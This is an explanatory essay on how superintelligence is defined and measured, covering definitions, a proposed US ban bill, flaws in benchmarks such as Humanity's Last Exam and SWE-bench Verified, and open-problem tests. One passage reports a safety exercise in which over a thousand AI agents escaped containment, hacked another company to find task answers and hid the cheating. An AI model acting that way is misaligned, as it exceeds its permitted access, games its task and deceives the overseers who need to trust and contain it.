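# Benchmark scores and superintelligence: which tasks would demonstrate transformative scientific ability

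## What is superintelligence, and why would anyone need to measure it?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly equals a human across the same range. For decades both terms described hypothetical machines, and nobody had much use for a test that would detect one. Such a test is now useful because AI systems earn top marks on exams that specialists wrote to be hard, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Critics reply that neither achievement settles whether the systems are superintelligent, and want to see them do harder things.

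The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, made the disagreement public. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and announced it on November 20, 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs over it and confirmed every step the next day. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result amazing but denied that AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work for months and a general intelligence would not have needed a guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, was alarmed by the proof. In a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent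 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that people had named this problem for three decades as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including AI research.

Marcus and Yudkowsky could both be right, because Marcus was talking about how general the system is and Yudkowsky was talking about how dangerous its successors may be. A theorem is only indirect evidence on either point.

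### Some terms from testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems, just as an eye chart cannot show which of two people has sharper eyesight if both can read the bottom line. A benchmark is contaminated when a system's training data, the material it learned from, contains test answers or strong hints of them. The system may then score perfectly while knowing very little about the subject.

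Evaluators often cannot directly test the ability they care about because doing so would be too slow, expensive or unsafe. They use a substitute called a proxy task, as a driving school might put a beginner in a simulator. In a full-task test, the system must achieve the whole outcome from start to finish, like a learner who drives across a city in traffic and parks without help from the instructor. How well any of these tests works depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. A written driving test has low construct validity as a test of driving ability, although it is good evidence that someone knows the road signs.

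### Definitions, from Bostrom to Google DeepMind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and most later writers start from his definition. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom also distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and far outperforms any existing organization. A quality superintelligence is about as fast as a human mind but vastly smarter. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how much counts as "greatly" or which humans to compare against.

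Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind tried to define the second of these in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system on two scales, performance and generality. The performance scale mostly uses percentiles of skilled adults, meaning people who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with people who know both languages.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 |
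|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) |

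The same five levels apply to general systems, where the fifth is ASI. In 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the first general level and placed no system at the higher ones. They defined the levels but did not provide a test for deciding which one a general system has reached.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. It uses AGI for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is Morris's "Competent" level. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts, not just individuals, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably outperform such a group, in perhaps a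 tenth of the time or less.

Taking 20,000 experts as an example, the human side of the comparison comes to

20,000 experts × 10 years = 200,000 person-years,

or 5,000 working lives of forty years each. The tenfold speed brings the ten years down to one. To match that by headcount alone, one would need 200,000 experts at work simultaneously, and would have to assume that the extra people never got in each other's way. "Tens of thousands" is loose, of course, and 50,000 experts would give half a million person-years. The more demanding part may be the breadth. An ASI has to clear this bar on virtually any problem, so one spectacular result is not enough.

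The comparison is limited to 2010 technology because humans achieve more with better tools and textbooks, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of humans could always match an ASI by first building one and then giving it the problem. The 2010 limit rules that out, but it also makes the experiment impossible to run, because the experts of 2010 are not available for another decade's work. An evaluator would have to use what research fields have achieved in the past to estimate what those experts would have done.

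Genewein and colleagues also considered a criterion they call human obsolescence, under which a system counts as ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They set this aside, partly because it could be a much higher threshold still. One could test for it by giving a system the same problem with and without human partners. If Marcus is right that Claude could not have succeeded on the Riemann proof without Alpöge, Claude would fail this test.

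The two DeepMind thresholds are far apart. A system that performed at expert level on every task, and above it on none, would have a wider range of expertise than any single human but fall well short of 20,000 specialists. Genewein and colleagues say this is arguably a form of superintelligence too, and place it between their AGI and their ASI.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

All of these definitions use people as the ruler. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among Genewein's coauthors, proposed one in 2007 that does not. The idea is that an intelligent agent does well in many different environments, so one should average its success over all of them:

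Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action given everything it has observed so far. Each μ is an environment, meaning a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards, such as a game of chess or a simulated laboratory. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

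The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so equal success counts 1,024 times as much in the first. Some weighting like this is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and the sum would otherwise have no limit.

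No computer can calculate this score exactly, mainly because of K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates μ requires ruling out every shorter program. The natural way is to run them all and see what they produce, but some will still be running after a century, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which of those will ever stop. Any program that simulates μ therefore gives an upper limit on K, but there may always be a shorter candidate that nobody can rule out. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, and a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

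Genewein and colleagues use the formula as a way of thinking about the scale. The top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the maximum score and that real machines can only approximate. Below that, the scale is continuous. Nothing in the mathematics marks where superintelligence begins, so any threshold is a convention. The formula also shows what a real benchmark leaves out, because a benchmark takes only a small, finite sample from E and weights it according to its designers' judgment. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. That sounds sensible, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are.

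Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, has tried to build a usable test from related mathematics. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil complained that most tests reward systems for behaving like an intelligent human. Zenil's team instead had AI models compress data into its essential features and predict what comes next. The models did poorly as the problems became more complex, and some newer ones did worse than their predecessors. Zenil concluded that the models were patching together things they had seen before and could do nothing new once these ran out. That conclusion dates from June 2026, and as a general claim it looks much weaker after the autumn's proofs. Zenil's definition of superintelligence is also unusually strict. It requires a system to be "superhuman and flawless", so one that outdid every research community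 on Earth but made occasional mistakes would meet Genewein's definition but not Zenil's.

### Superhuman in one field, superhuman in general, dangerous

Much of the public argument treats these as one property. They come apart quite easily.

AlphaGo plays Go better than people do and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, but Genewein and colleagues don't count either as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. AI may now be superhuman in mathematics too. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, written a week after the proof, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavors. Even if that is correct, it tells us little about AI's ability to do chemistry or run a company unless the methods transfer. In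 Yudkowsky's own version of the argument, they transfer only to things that one can definitely test, and it isn't obvious that one can definitely test whether a research question is worth a decade of work.

Danger is even less closely tied to superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts a safety exercise at OpenAI, another leading AI company, in which more than a thousand of the company's AI agents escaped containment, hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. That took hacking skill, large numbers and weak containment, but not superiority across all human domains. A system could be dangerous without being superhuman at anything if it gave many people an ability that only a few experts have now. This is why AI companies set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities separately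 from any claim about general intelligence. Great intelligence also does not bring unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would still face physical and mathematical limits, and might never cure aging.

Official US usage has made the term less clear by applying it to AI in general, which would include a spam filter. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The US standards agency's general page on its AI work, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), has carried the same label since an edit on September 30, 2026.

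### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Loose use of the word "superintelligence" matters more once it appears in criminal law. Some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have put forward bills to ban it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), on September 23, 2026. It has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it long odds from the start in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027.

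According to Stan's (2026) summary in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. A dangerous enough system therefore qualifies even if it isn't generally superior to humans. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches humans is an AGI in Genewein's sense, so the new wording raised the threshold by a whole category. It still doesn't specify which humans a system must beat. Beating the median adult in most domains is far easier than beating specialists, and a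 prosecutor would presumably argue for the first standard and a defendant for the second.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. Developers can easily count operations, but the number needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that training becomes three to six times more efficient each year. At those rates, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about fifteen months to two years. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ instead, according to the summary on Congress Docket, and includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence.

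A third provision creates the greatest need for testing. The bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such traits. Roll Call names the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The list also includes getting around restrictions in order to hack into computers, and its first item is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill. Having just one of these traits makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Penalties run to 20 years in prison and cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so whether a company had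 tested its system, and what the tests showed, could become evidence at a trial.

Turning each trait into a test with a pass mark would be difficult. A test for deceiving humans would have to exclude a poker program that bluffs, since the sponsors surely don't mean that. For weapons, the evaluator has to find out whether the ability exists without helping to create it. Automation of AI research looks easier to measure, since companies already publish figures. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems were completing 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The evaluation group METR has estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of AI's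 part in the research.

Reason grants that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerated. But "automate" has no such qualifier, and the bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the leading companies' current models would be illegal the day the bill took effect. The reading is hard to dismiss because the bill doesn't say what percentage of the research must be automated. But a regulator might equally take "automate" to mean the whole process, and 26 percent is well short of that. Casar now wants a narrower bill in the next Congress, aimed at AI that designs and builds better AI. Its drafters will have to decide how much of that work an AI must do for the bill to cover it.

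## Why does a high benchmark score not show superintelligence?

Critics doubt that even a perfect score on a very hard exam would show that a system is superintelligent, though such an exam would be the simplest test. The best-known exam of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025, when the leading models scored below 10 percent. By the summer of 2026, the best model scored above 55 percent. The critics have several reasons for their doubt, which people often conflate, and some are much better than others.

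### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam written by nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Questions reached human reviewers only if the leading AI models failed them. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the 2,500 public questions, plus a private set that the organizers hold back to catch models that have only memorized the public one.

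Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the exam. In other subjects, one question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organizers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction.

Scores rose quickly. The later figures in the table come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and from the *Humanity's Last Exam* results page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

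| Model | Period | HLE score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | Phan and colleagues |
| o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | Phan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | Phan and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | Phan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Early 2026 | 40.4% (text-only questions) | Zhai and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |

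The first two scores are low partly because the questions were selected to be ones that GPT-4o, o1 and other models got wrong. The table stops in the summer because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its overall index that October with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the new version in November and GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

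Phan and colleagues, who created Humanity's Last Exam, write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". A high score alone would therefore not show superintelligence, which requires more than general intelligence.

### Questions that experts can answer

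To mark an exam, someone has to know the answers. An exam can therefore show that a system has caught up with the people who wrote it, but it is bad at showing how far the system has gone past them. A standard model from educational testing makes this precise:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and P is the chance of a correct answer. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e (about 2.7). Fitting the model to a real exam requires a grid of right and wrong answers, such as the one in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers 19 AI models and 1,792 of the questions.

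Suppose two systems take an exam of 100 questions, all as hard as experts can make them. System A's ability is 3 units above the difficulty of the questions, and system B's is 6 units above.

A: 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 95.3 percent

B: 1 / (1 + e^(−6)) = 99.8 percent

B is as far above A as A is above the questions, and its odds of getting any one of them right are 20 times A's, but it scores only 4.5 points higher. A third system, C, another 3 units up, would score 99.99 percent. An examiner would need about 1,900 questions to separate B from C by two standard errors, which is twice the typical difference that luck alone would produce. A real exam also has easier questions, on which the three systems' scores would be even closer.

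The usual remedy is a harder exam. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve like this one to put models and benchmarks on a common scale. Two models that both get nearly full marks on one benchmark can still score differently on a harder one, and the overlaps between benchmarks link the whole series. This works only as long as somebody can write a harder exam. Nobody can write one beyond the level of the best experts, except by setting questions that nobody has answered but whose solutions a computer can check, as the research group Epoch AI does in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Even with a common scale, *General capability* argues, benchmark data can rank systems but not measure how much better one is than another, so "3 units" in the example has no obvious meaning outside the exam.

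I think this argument is hard to answer as a point about depth, and writing the questions more carefully would not avoid it. But it overlooks breadth. HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, and no human could do well in all of them. A system that answered nearly every question correctly would have broader knowledge than anyone alive, which is roughly the level that Genewein and colleagues place between AGI and ASI.

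### Mistakes in the answer key

Answer keys contain errors, and near the top of the scale these matter more than the systems' own errors. Suppose that 5 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, so that correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. A's score falls to 0.95 × 95.3 = 90.5 percent and B's to 94.8 percent, which still leaves a gap of 4.3 points. But if A and B answer different sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is now about 3.7 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Giving both systems the same questions helps a good deal, because they then lose the same marks to the faulty key.

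Errors in the answer key account for about half of the marks A loses and 95 percent of those B loses. Anyone who reviews B's marked mistakes to find its weaknesses will therefore mostly find correct answers.

Real answer keys can be much worse than this. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes its finding that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with 29 percent of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

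FutureHouse blamed the wrong answer keys on the incentive for contributors, who won prizes for questions that no model could answer. A wrong key is one of the most reliable ways to make every model fail. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and every model failed them, those questions would have made up 2,100 of the 13,000 that remained, or 16 percent. The true starting rate is unknown, and reviewers presumably caught some of the errors, but selecting questions that every model fails will always raise the share with wrong keys.

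Phan and colleagues dispute the size of the problem. They reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent only when they counted every question on which even one reviewer disagreed. For the whole public exam they estimate 15.4 percent. They add that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to find in the literature. Such an answer may well be right, but if hardly anyone can check it, a system that disagrees with it has not clearly failed.

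Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which does not count toward scores, but others reversed the answer. One question concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the acceptance rate if both were the same model. The answer key gave a rate slightly below 100%, because of tiny differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic, but in theory the rate is 100%.

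On questions with a corrected problem or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 percent. It had trailed Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the faulty versions but beat both on the corrected ones. Over the whole exam, most models gained 7 to 10 points. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were in the comparison. They also used AI models to help find the errors, which could bias the corrected answers toward those that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and a gain of nearly 40 points is too large for a slight bias to explain.

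If the 15.4 percent estimate is right, a flawless system would score about 85 percent on the original HLE. Claude Fable 5 scored about 30 points below that, so the errors had not yet made the exam useless. But a score in the high nineties would suggest that the system had learned the answer key, including its errors.

### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the system reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Although three experts had reviewed each problem, OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

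The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. Engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

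That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A system that wrote good code but had no information about the hidden tests would therefore be expected to score at most about 84 percent, and the leaders were only three points below that. They also solved some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added the setting.

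OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

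A developer can also inflate a score without leaked answers by training heavily on questions like those in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls this by its common name, "benchmaxxing", and describes models that score well but lag in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. HLE is vulnerable to both problems because its questions are public, so Phan and colleagues list models released after the exam separately.

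Contamination explains a good part of some benchmark scores, but it does not explain AI progress in general. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could not have leaked because none existed. Epoch AI found that models had improved at puzzles from a game whose identity it keeps secret, and that they wrote large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Private tests are also a fairly good defense against contamination, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60 percent of its index on tests with hidden questions or answers. But secrecy does not raise a test's ceiling, because experts could still answer the questions that experts wrote.

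### Closed questions and research

Someone taking an exam can assume that each question is worth asking and has a short answer. Researchers have to choose a problem without that assurance, notice when an approach is going nowhere, and decide when the evidence is good enough. HLE tests none of these skills, as its makers acknowledge.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared the classic reasoning benchmark obsolete. Such benchmarks used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features, or the assumption that human experts do better than the AI. Graders could use institutions in which people already judge each other's work, and the article suggests best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story contests. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad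 took this approach when they marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Newer tests, such as ASI-Bench, set research tasks directly.

Performance on more open-ended work lags behind exam scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of general capability. Epoch AI is one small employer with its own idea of good work, but this result is hard to reconcile with the view that those two models are superintelligent.

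The argument shows only that a high score doesn't prove research ability, but people who use it tend to forget that the ability may still be present. In August 2026, Epoch AI still thought that AI's mathematical insights were, by mathematicians' accounts, the sort that humans regularly have. The autumn's proofs came later, and no exam score had settled beforehand whether they were possible.

### Exams for human learners

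The most fundamental objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An exam samples a tiny part of what a person knows, and the examiner infers the rest. This inference works because certain human abilities usually occur together. Someone who can translate a Palmyrene inscription has almost certainly studied for years, can read a bus timetable, and could learn a related script faster than most people, so examiners don't test for those things. An AI system reaches the same answer by a different route, so it may not have the other abilities.

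*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to get all four right, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. Much of this drop is expected, because a model with a 97 percent chance on each of four independent tries would get all four right only 88.5 percent of the time. The benchmark also favors prompts on which a failure would be surprising, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual tasks. Still, a person who could do HLE's mathematics would not miscount the mugs so often, and the item model above does not allow for a test-taker who does both.

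High benchmark scores also don't show that a model can learn from practice. Epoch AI has models play a long and complicated board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, they played reasonably well the first time and improved little, if at all, with practice. A human with exam scores anywhere near theirs would be much better by the tenth game. Exams for humans don't need to test this ability, because people have to learn the material to pass.

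A model's score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is good evidence of how it will do on other hard academic questions with short answers. But we can't infer from the score that the model can do what a person with the same score could do. That inference can also lead us to underestimate a model, which may lose a mark on a chemistry question because it misread a diagram, even though its chemistry is fine.

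### What the scores do track

Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, even across subjects that have little to do with each other. This is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pattern gives defenders of benchmarks a good argument that scores are not mostly the result of leaked answers and narrow coaching. If they were, one would expect a model's results to vary widely from one test to the next.

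It is less clear why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, something like IQ in humans. Or companies may work on every important subject before each release, for instance by buying training data for each, in which case the scores rise together without a common cause inside the model. A high index would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence under the first explanation than under the second. The two explanations also imply different results on tasks that no company has prepared for, so secret and unusual tests would be more useful for telling them apart than another exam in a popular subject.

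A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies across tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software tests. These modest gaps are consistent with a strong common factor and some specialization.

The second reply is that the sequence of beaten tests is itself evidence. The first was MMLU, a broad exam from 2021, on which models scored above 90 percent. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it was saturated. That month OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Any one of these results might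 have a mundane explanation, but it is much harder to find one for all of them, because different people designed the tests and several were trying to make a test that would last.

The pattern is partly an artifact, because designers of new tests remove the questions that current models can answer, so scores start low and have little room to fall. The best model scores 12 percent on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a November 2026 benchmark that covers fields from chip design to law, but that doesn't mean AI has suddenly declined. Removing those questions explains the low start but not why scores then climb so fast on questions that designers chose without knowing how later models would work. The sequence is good evidence that ability is rising quickly across many fields, but weak evidence of how far it has risen above human experts, because nearly all the tests share the same ceiling.

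### Moving the goalposts

The remaining reply is that each time a system passes a test, critics say the test never measured intelligence and propose another. If no result could change their minds, their demand for harder evidence is not serious.

Test designers have also changed their standards. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The abstract of the 2026 version calls it only an expert-level one, and the paper mostly avoids the full name. Nine months after that version appeared, HLE had a successor in a leading index.

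Whether it is fair to move the goalposts depends largely on when and why the critic does it. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because an audit found faults in the problems, which would have been there whichever company was ahead. Phan and colleagues said that a high score on their benchmark would not show AGI when the best result in their paper was 25.3 percent, so a critic who repeats this when a model reaches 80 percent is not moving the goalposts. A critic can also fairly accept a score as proof of expert knowledge and ask for more before calling a model superintelligent, because superintelligence has meant something far above human level since at least Bostrom's 2014 definition.

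The charge is more serious for anyone who named a specific achievement in advance and discounted it afterward. Yudkowsky says that people did this with the Riemann hypothesis for three decades. Marcus objects that a general intelligence would not have needed months of guidance. That is a reasonable condition, but it would be more convincing from a critic who had written it down before the proof.

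## How can a test be graded if no human can pass it?

An exam with a human answer key loses its value near the level of the people who wrote it. A test can go further if its problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, because the examiner then doesn't need to know the answer. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole went to the blackboard at a meeting and multiplied out

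193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

The number on the right is 2^67 − 1, and the calculation showed that it isn't prime. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors. Anyone in the audience could have checked them in a few minutes.

Nobody knows how general this asymmetry is. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no, but the question is still open. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported "dual proofs" of a related conjecture, VP versus VNP, in December 2026. Test designers can manage without the general answer if they have particular problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and a quick way to recognize a solution.

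A test made of such problems is an open-problem test. It partly answers the complaint about moving goalposts, because the designers publish the problem and the conditions for a pass before any system has passed. Critics can still say that the problem never mattered, so the choice of problem matters a lot.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is the best-known test of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that launched the pilot version, AI systems had already solved several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it was difficult to tell whether those problems were significant or how hard anyone had tried to solve them. Working mathematicians propose problems for the benchmark that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board keeps those it considers at least "Moderately Interesting", the lowest tier described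 in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

Every problem must also have a verifier, a computer program that checks whether a proposed solution works. A call for contributors on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, asks for this program, a history of the problem, and the exact wording to give to AI systems. The verifier is usually the expensive part, and the fee depends mostly on its complexity.

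One problem on Epoch AI's published list is to find a genus 2 curve with a "torsion point" of prime order at least 31. Mathematicians can add points associated with such a curve, and a torsion point of this kind comes back to zero after 31 additions, or some larger prime number of them. Nobody has found such a curve, but if somebody proposes one, a computer can do the additions almost at once.

The verifier can confirm that a curve meets the requirements but not that no such curve exists, so a system that proved there was none would settle the question and still fail the test. Failure on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of anything, because the problem may be a little beyond the system, far beyond it, or impossible as posed. Epoch AI accepts that such problems may not produce a simple accuracy score and suggests treating each as a case study. A mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's commentary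 on the benchmark expects solutions to come in batches, with long gaps between them, as new models make whole classes of problems tractable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the problems in 2026. It concerns hypergraphs, which consist of points and groups of those points. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have without containing a certain pattern of size greater than n. Mathematicians had a construction that gave a lower limit, k_n, and the problem was to beat it by a constant factor. The project's entry in Reservoir, an index of Lean software packages, describes a construction that beats it by a factor approaching 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. There was already an upper limit, which the mathematicians Brian and Larson had proved:

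H(n) < n ln n + γn + ½, where γ is about 0.577.

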